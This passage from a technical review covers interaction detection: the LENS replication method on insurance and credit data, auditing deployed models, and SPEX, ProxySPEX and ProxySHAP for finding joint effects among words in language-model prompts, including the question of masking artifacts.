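Raising the minimum strength is a poor way to remove proxy pairs. In the XGBoost runs, most of them disappeared only when the threshold reached 10% of the spread of the predictions, and at that level LENS also lost 84% of the benchmark pairs it should have found. The neural network had some proxy pairs too. When Gao and Sun lowered the threshold from 2% to 1%, its average FDP rose from 0.03 to 0.36.

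Closer copies could cause the opposite problem. According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), when correlated features have identical distributions, a model can use any of them first, depending on sampling and tie-breaking. If the discovery model relied on $x_2$ and the confirmation model on $x_4$, a real interaction might fail to replicate for either pair. This did not happen at a correlation of 0.9, where LENS found the true pair in every run.

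Counting a proxy pair as completely false may also be too harsh. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) proposes a measure for single features in which choosing a near-copy of the true feature is only a small error. That error shrinks to zero as the correlation between the two approaches 1. By a similar measure for pairs, a list containing only $x_1$ and $x_4$ would be mostly right.

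### Car insurance

The French motor insurance data contain 678,013 policies with nine rating factors, which form 36 pairs. Gao and Sun kept a fifth of the policies for measuring accuracy and divided the rest into the three parts. They repeated this five times with different splits. Here are two pairs from the first split, with strengths on the scale of the log claim rate:

| | Vehicle age and brand | Vehicle age and region |
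|---|---|---|
| Rank in the discovery model | 1 | 5 |
| Strength | 0.151 | 0.060 |
| Replication ratio | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Reproduced strength | 0.118 | 0.002 |
| Highest threshold | 0.038 | 0.015 |
| On the list | Yes | No |

The reason for the difference is visible in the residual tables. For new cars of brand B12, the discovery model had a large correction of 0.85 on the log claim rate, and the confirmation model's was 0.70. For vehicle age and region, the discovery model's correction for new cars differed by region. The confirmation model's corrections were about as large but matched the discovery model's in only one region, which had 0.4% of the policies. Some regions had only a few hundred new cars in each part of the data, so both models had probably fitted noise.

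The result held across the five splits. Vehicle age and region was the fourth strongest pair on average, but the confirmation model never reproduced more than 21% of its pattern, and LENS always dropped it. Vehicle power and driver age ranked only about 20th, but the confirmation model reproduced 80% of that pair's pattern on average, and LENS always kept it.

LENS returned 12 pairs on average, and 11 pairs appeared in at least four of the five splits. According to Gao and Sun, these 11 include all five interactions that the actuaries Schelldorfer and Wüthrich had identified. *Detection of Interacting Variables for Generalized Linear Models via Neural Networks* (Havrylenko and Heger, 2022) searched for interactions that insurers could add to their pricing formulas. The 11 pairs also include all five with a nonzero $H$ in that paper's boosted model. The paper's neural network results matched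 LENS less closely. The network ranked several pairs with regional factors highly, and the paper's selection procedure recommended combining region with the bonus-malus level (a rating of the driver's claims history), a pair that LENS kept in only one split.

The selected pairs also improved predictions. Gao and Sun added pairs to an additive model and measured how much of its accuracy gap with XGBoost they closed. The pairs from LENS closed 45% of the gap, the seven strongest pairs closed 28%, and all 36 pairs closed about half. When each model was trained on only 20,000 policies, XGBoost predicted worse than the additive model. Adding the six or seven pairs that LENS found in XGBoost to the additive model still gave better predictions than either model alone.

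### Two credit datasets

Gao and Sun also ran LENS on 10,459 credit applications (the HELOC data) and on records of 30,000 credit card holders. Both datasets have 23 features and 253 pairs. XGBoost predicted slightly worse than an additive model on both, so there was little sign of useful interactions. LENS kept an average of 2 pairs for the applications and 5 for the card holders. Adding them to the additive model left its accuracy unchanged on the first dataset and improved it slightly on the second. Without the 2% threshold, the lists grew to 23 and 35 pairs, and adding those made the predictions worse.

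Even the short lists varied across splits. For the credit applications, they had almost no pairs in common. For the card holders, only one pair appeared in all five splits, which combined the latest month's repayment status with one of the bill amounts. Gao and Sun call a short, unstable list "the honest answer" when interactions are weak.

LENS dropped some interactions, which is reasonable for someone who wants to improve an additive model, but a bank that uses the XGBoost model itself would still be acting on them.

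### Auditing a deployed model

LENS tests whether a training method learns a pair again from new data. It doesn't test the deployed model, which is normally a third model trained on all the data. That model was trained on about three times as many cases as either LENS model, so it may have learned real interactions that they could not. In the insurance data, the list grew from 6.6 pairs with 20,000 policies per model to 9 with 50,000 and 12 with about 180,000. LENS also misses interactions that cancel out in the averaged surface.

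Both models come from the same training method, so anything that method does consistently will replicate, including proxy pairs and shared errors in regions without data. Training the confirmation model with a different method would remove some of these patterns, but it would also remove real interactions that only one of the methods can learn. Gao and Sun haven't tested this version. Methods can disagree a lot on small datasets. In DIAMOND's analysis of 442 diabetes patients, three types of model pointed to an interaction between body-mass index and triglycerides, while a transformer pointed to two other pairs.

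An auditor with fresh cases and their outcomes could examine the deployed model more directly by using it as the discovery model. The auditor would train only the confirmation model, with the developer's method, on some of the new cases and use the rest for evaluation. The reasoning behind LENS still applies, because it only requires that the two models learn from separate data and that the auditor fixes the thresholds in advance. A strong pair with a low replication ratio would then be a peculiarity of the deployed model, and the audit report should include it with a note that retraining would probably change it.

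The number of queries could be an obstacle. With 50 features and 3,000 rows, computing the discovery tables takes about 530 million predictions from the deployed model. Averaging over 100 rows would reduce this to about 18 million but make the tables noisier. Using fewer grid values per feature would reduce the number further.

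## Finding joint effects among a language model's inputs

In an audit of a language model, the features are the words, sentences or documents in a prompt, and there may be thousands of them. An auditor can mask a feature by replacing it with a placeholder, but can't raise or lower it like a number. Each feature is either present or masked, so a prompt with $n$ features has $2^n$ possible versions.

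The auditor usually examines one prompt at a time and has to decide what counts as a feature and what counts as the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists both choices among the difficulties specific to language models. For a classifier, the output can be the score of one class. For generated text, it is often the probability the model assigns to its original answer when given the masked prompt.

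Each masked prompt requires a model call. If there are only a few features, the auditor can try every combination. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) did this for five components of an AI agent's instructions, which have only 32 combinations, and concluded that choosing components greedily is unreliable because the components often don't show diminishing returns. But a 1,000-word prompt has 499,500 pairs of words and about 166 million triples.

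### Where single-word scores mislead

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" turns the predicted sentiment from positive to negative. With invented scores, the four versions might look like this:

| | "fails" masked | "fails" present |
|---|---|---|
| "never" masked | 0 | $-1$ |
| "never" present | $-1$ | 1 |

The word "fails" lowers the score by 1 when "never" is masked and raises it by 2 when "never" is present. The Shapley value of each word is $\tfrac12(-1) + \tfrac12(2) = 0.5$, so a single-word ranking lists "fails" as mildly positive. The Shapley interaction value of the pair is $1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 3$.

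Redundant features also mislead. If two documents both contain the answer to a question, masking only one changes nothing, even though the model needs at least one of them. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) scores each retrieved document separately, using about ten calls per document. It acknowledges that assuming the documents are independent is unrealistic, because documents retrieved for the same question tend to overlap.

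To search for interactions, Kang and colleagues rewrite the table as a sum. Let $x_i$ be 1 if word $i$ is masked and $-1$ if it is present. The scores above are then

$$f = -\tfrac14 - \tfrac14x_1 - \tfrac14x_2 + \tfrac34x_1x_2 .$$

Any function of $n$ masks has such a form, with one coefficient $F(T)$ for every set of features $T$:

$$f(x) = \sum_T F(T)\prod_{i\in T}x_i .$$

These are Fourier coefficients. If all masked versions are equally common, the squared coefficient of a pair is the energy of its residual table, and the squares of all the coefficients except the constant add up to the variance of the output. In the example, the pair accounts for 82% of the variance and the single words for 18%. Faithfulness is the share of the variance across random masks that an approximation explains, so the best additive approximation has a faithfulness of 0.18.

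### How SPEX finds the large coefficients

A 500-word prompt has $2^{500}$ coefficients. SPEX relies on most of them being close to zero and on the large ones involving only a few features each. It then works as follows:

1. Draw eight random sets of features, each with about half of the features in it. Switching these sets on and off in every combination gives 256 masks. (A feature that belongs to two active sets switches twice, so it ends up where it started.)
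2. Run the model on the 256 masked prompts and apply a Fourier transform to the outputs. This gives 256 sums, and each of the unknown coefficients contributes to exactly one of them. Repeat with two more draws of eight sets.
3. Find out which features belong to the large coefficient in each sum, by flipping some features in all the masks and running the model again.
4. Subtract every coefficient found from the other sums that contain it. This may leave another large coefficient alone in its sum, so repeat until nothing new appears.

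If there are 100 large coefficients, about two thirds of them will be the only large one in their sum in any one draw. Only about 3% will share a sum with another large one in all three draws, and step 4 can separate many of those.

Suppose the only large coefficient in a sum belongs to the pair of words 3 and 4. Flipping word 3 in every mask, from masked to present or back, changes the sign of the sum. Flipping word 5 doesn't, and flipping words 3 and 4 together changes the sign twice, which leaves it the same. Flipping one word at a time would identify the pair but take 500 rounds. SPEX instead flips sets of words taken from an error-correcting code of the kind used in digital communications. The pattern of sign changes then identifies the features even if the many small coefficients corrupt a few of the signs. In the published experiments, the code was set up to handle interactions of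 up to about five features.

With 500 words, this takes 50 rounds of flips plus the original masks, or $3 \times 256 \times 51 = 39{,}168$ calls in total. They can all run in parallel because SPEX fixes the masks in advance.

Kang and colleagues measured faithfulness on 10,000 new random masks per prompt. LIME fits a linear model that gives more weight to lightly masked prompts. A feature's Banzhaf value is its average effect over all masks. The question-answering tasks are HotpotQA, which requires facts from several articles, and DROP, which requires counting, sorting or arithmetic.

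| Task and features | Model | Features per prompt | Calls | SPEX | LIME | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, words | DistilBERT | 32–63 | 22,000–28,000 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Film reviews, words | DistilBERT | 1,024–2,047 | about 43,000 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA, sentences | Llama 3.2 3B | 64–127 | 28,000–31,000 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| DROP, words | Llama 3.2 3B | 512–1,023 | 39,000–43,000 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

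SHAP had negative faithfulness in all four rows, but the comparison is unfair because Shapley values are meant to add up to the output for the full prompt, not to predict outputs for random masks. SPEX's gain over LIME and Banzhaf values was large for short reviews and modest for long prompts. SPEX left almost half the variance unexplained on DROP.

When there are few enough features to list every pair, the search may be unnecessary. For HotpotQA prompts with 32 to 63 sentences, a regression on all pairs had a faithfulness of 0.59, compared with 0.57 for SPEX.

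### ProxySPEX

Tens of thousands of calls per prompt is too many for a large model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number by using a version of the heredity assumption: a large interaction usually comes with large coefficients for its smaller parts. The method has four steps:

1. Mask random subsets of the features and run the model on each masked prompt.
2. Train gradient-boosted trees to predict the model's output from the mask.
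3. Read the Fourier coefficients off the trees and keep the largest. About 200 were enough in the experiments.
4. Re-estimate these coefficients by regression on the same outputs, if that lowers the cross-validated error.

Step 3 is exact and needs no model calls. Suppose a tree splits once, predicting 1 when a word is masked ($x = 1$) and 3 when it is present ($x = -1$). This tree equals $2 - x$, so its constant term is 2 and its coefficient on $x$ is $-1$. Deeper trees follow the same rule at every split.

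Trees suit this structure because they grow one split at a time. In the "never fails" table, the average score is $-0.5$ with "never" masked and 0 with it present, so splitting on "never" improves the tree's fit. Later splits will then capture the different effect of "fails" on each side.

Butler and colleagues used between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ masks, which is 1,300 to 5,300 calls for 100 sentences and 9,000 to 36,000 for 500 words. They tested film reviews with DistilBERT, HotpotQA and DROP with Llama models, and captioned images with CLIP, a model that matches images to text. ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful on average than the lasso, which fits single features only. On the reviews and captions, it needed about a tenth of the calls that SPEX needed for the same faithfulness. The saving in time was smaller, roughly a factor of three for DistilBERT and five for CLIP.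 (The main text and the appendix name different Llama models, with 8 and 3 billion parameters, so it is unclear which one produced the question-answering results.)

### ProxySHAP

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, May 2026) introduces a successor called ProxySHAP. It also trains trees on the model's outputs on masked inputs, but it computes exact Shapley interaction values from the trees much faster. ProxySHAP can also correct for what the trees missed. It estimates the interactions left in the differences between the model's real outputs and the trees' predictions, then adds them to the result.

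ProxySHAP had lower error than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets. This is weak evidence about long prompts, because the only language-only task was DistilBERT on film reviews with 14 features. The tests with more than 1,000 features used tabular data and tree-based models, which probably favours a method that approximates the model with trees. The closest test to a long prompt was CLIP with 60 to 72 image patches and words, where ProxySHAP again did better than ProxySPEX for the same number of model calls.

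The correction is of limited use for prompts of realistic length. Its random error grows with the number of features, and Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features. With more features, the number of calls should be far larger than $n^{k-1}$ for interactions of $k$ features, or far more than 250,000 for triples in a 500-word prompt. In the CLIP test, the correction took much longer to compute and didn't improve the estimates.

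### Pure interactions

Without the correction, both tree-based methods depend on interactions having detectable parts. Butler and colleagues simulated a function made up of ten five-feature interactions with no smaller parts, and they acknowledge as a limitation that the boosted trees approximated it poorly. The trees fail for the same reason as with the product $x_1x_2$, but the problem is worse because no split helps in a five-way interaction until four of its features are already on the path. SPEX doesn't rely on smaller parts, but the simulation compared the trees with other proxy models, not with SPEX.

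How much this matters depends on how common pure interactions are in real language models. Butler and colleagues measured this with SPEX, a fair choice because it can find interactions whether or not their smaller subsets also have effects. For each feature set with one of the largest coefficients, they removed one feature at a time and checked whether the remaining set also had one of the largest coefficients. On average, more than 80% of these smaller sets did.

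That figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it also counts single features, which pass whenever the constant is on the list. For example, a list containing the constant, feature 1, feature 2, and the pair of features 3 and 4 scores 75%, even though neither feature 3 nor feature 4 is listed on its own. The measurements also covered only 20 film reviews with DistilBERT and 20 captioned images with CLIP. Neither model generates text, so the rate for models that do is unknown.

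An auditor can look for pure pairs by computing JCIS scores from the outputs ProxySPEX has already collected, with no further model calls. These scores don't depend on main effects. With 10,000 masks of a 1,000-word prompt, the highest of the 499,500 pair scores would be about 0.05 by chance alone. A pair that accounts for 1% of the variance has a score of 0.1, so it would stand out. The approach doesn't extend to pure interactions of five features, because there are about eight trillion sets to check.

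### Prompts with half the words missing

Random masking removes the correlation between features, but it creates strange prompts. In a 1,000-word prompt, nearly every random mask hides between 450 and 550 words. The model must extrapolate, as it does when an auditor shuffles correlated columns. Some of the interactions may therefore reflect only how the model reacts to damaged text.

In the "never fails" table, if the model had given the sentence a score of 1 instead of 0 with both words masked, the coefficients of the single words would be zero and the interaction would be pure. Whether ProxySPEX can easily find the pair therefore depends on that one score.

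Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) argues that a mask token removes a word's meaning while keeping the input similar to what the model has seen before. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that this is true of its own model, which learned to fill in masked words at every position, but that models trained to predict the next word never learned to treat any placeholder as missing information. The second argument seems stronger for the Llama models, which were trained to predict the next word. Even for DistilBERT, which saw mask tokens in training, these experiments used a different placeholder, the token for unknown words.

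Heavy masking could also undermine the search. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) gives conditions that guarantee few large interactions, one of which is that the average output doesn't fall too sharply as fewer inputs remain visible. Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail when interactions aren't sparse.

Neither the SPEX paper nor the ProxySPEX paper measures how many of the reported interactions are artifacts of masking, and no later work seems to have measured it either. Faithfulness scores can't distinguish these artifacts from genuine interactions, because the test prompts are masked as heavily as the training prompts, so an interaction that exists only in masked text also raises faithfulness.

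Some indirect evidence comes from a trolley problem that Kang and colleagues altered so that the trolley is heading away from the five people. The prompt asks whether it is true that you should not pull the lever. GPT-4o mini wrongly answered "false" 92% of the time. SHAP attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a four-way interaction among both occurrences, "pulling" and "lever". *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that replaced words with synonyms instead of masking them. Replacing "trolley" with synonyms such as "tram" made little difference, but replacing all four words cut the failure rate to almost zero.

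So this finding holds in normal text, at least for one prompt and one model. The check doesn't show that all four words are needed, because Butler and colleagues don't report what happens when only "pulling" and "lever" change.

Deleting features avoids the need for placeholders. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) removes whole sentences and joins the rest, although a remaining "she" or "this" may then refer to nothing. Rewriting the prompt by hand is practical for the few interactions that end up in an audit report. Each pair needs three rewritten prompts, one for each feature alone and one for both. Testing ten pairs with five wordings of each rewritten prompt therefore takes 150 calls, whereas the search used thousands.
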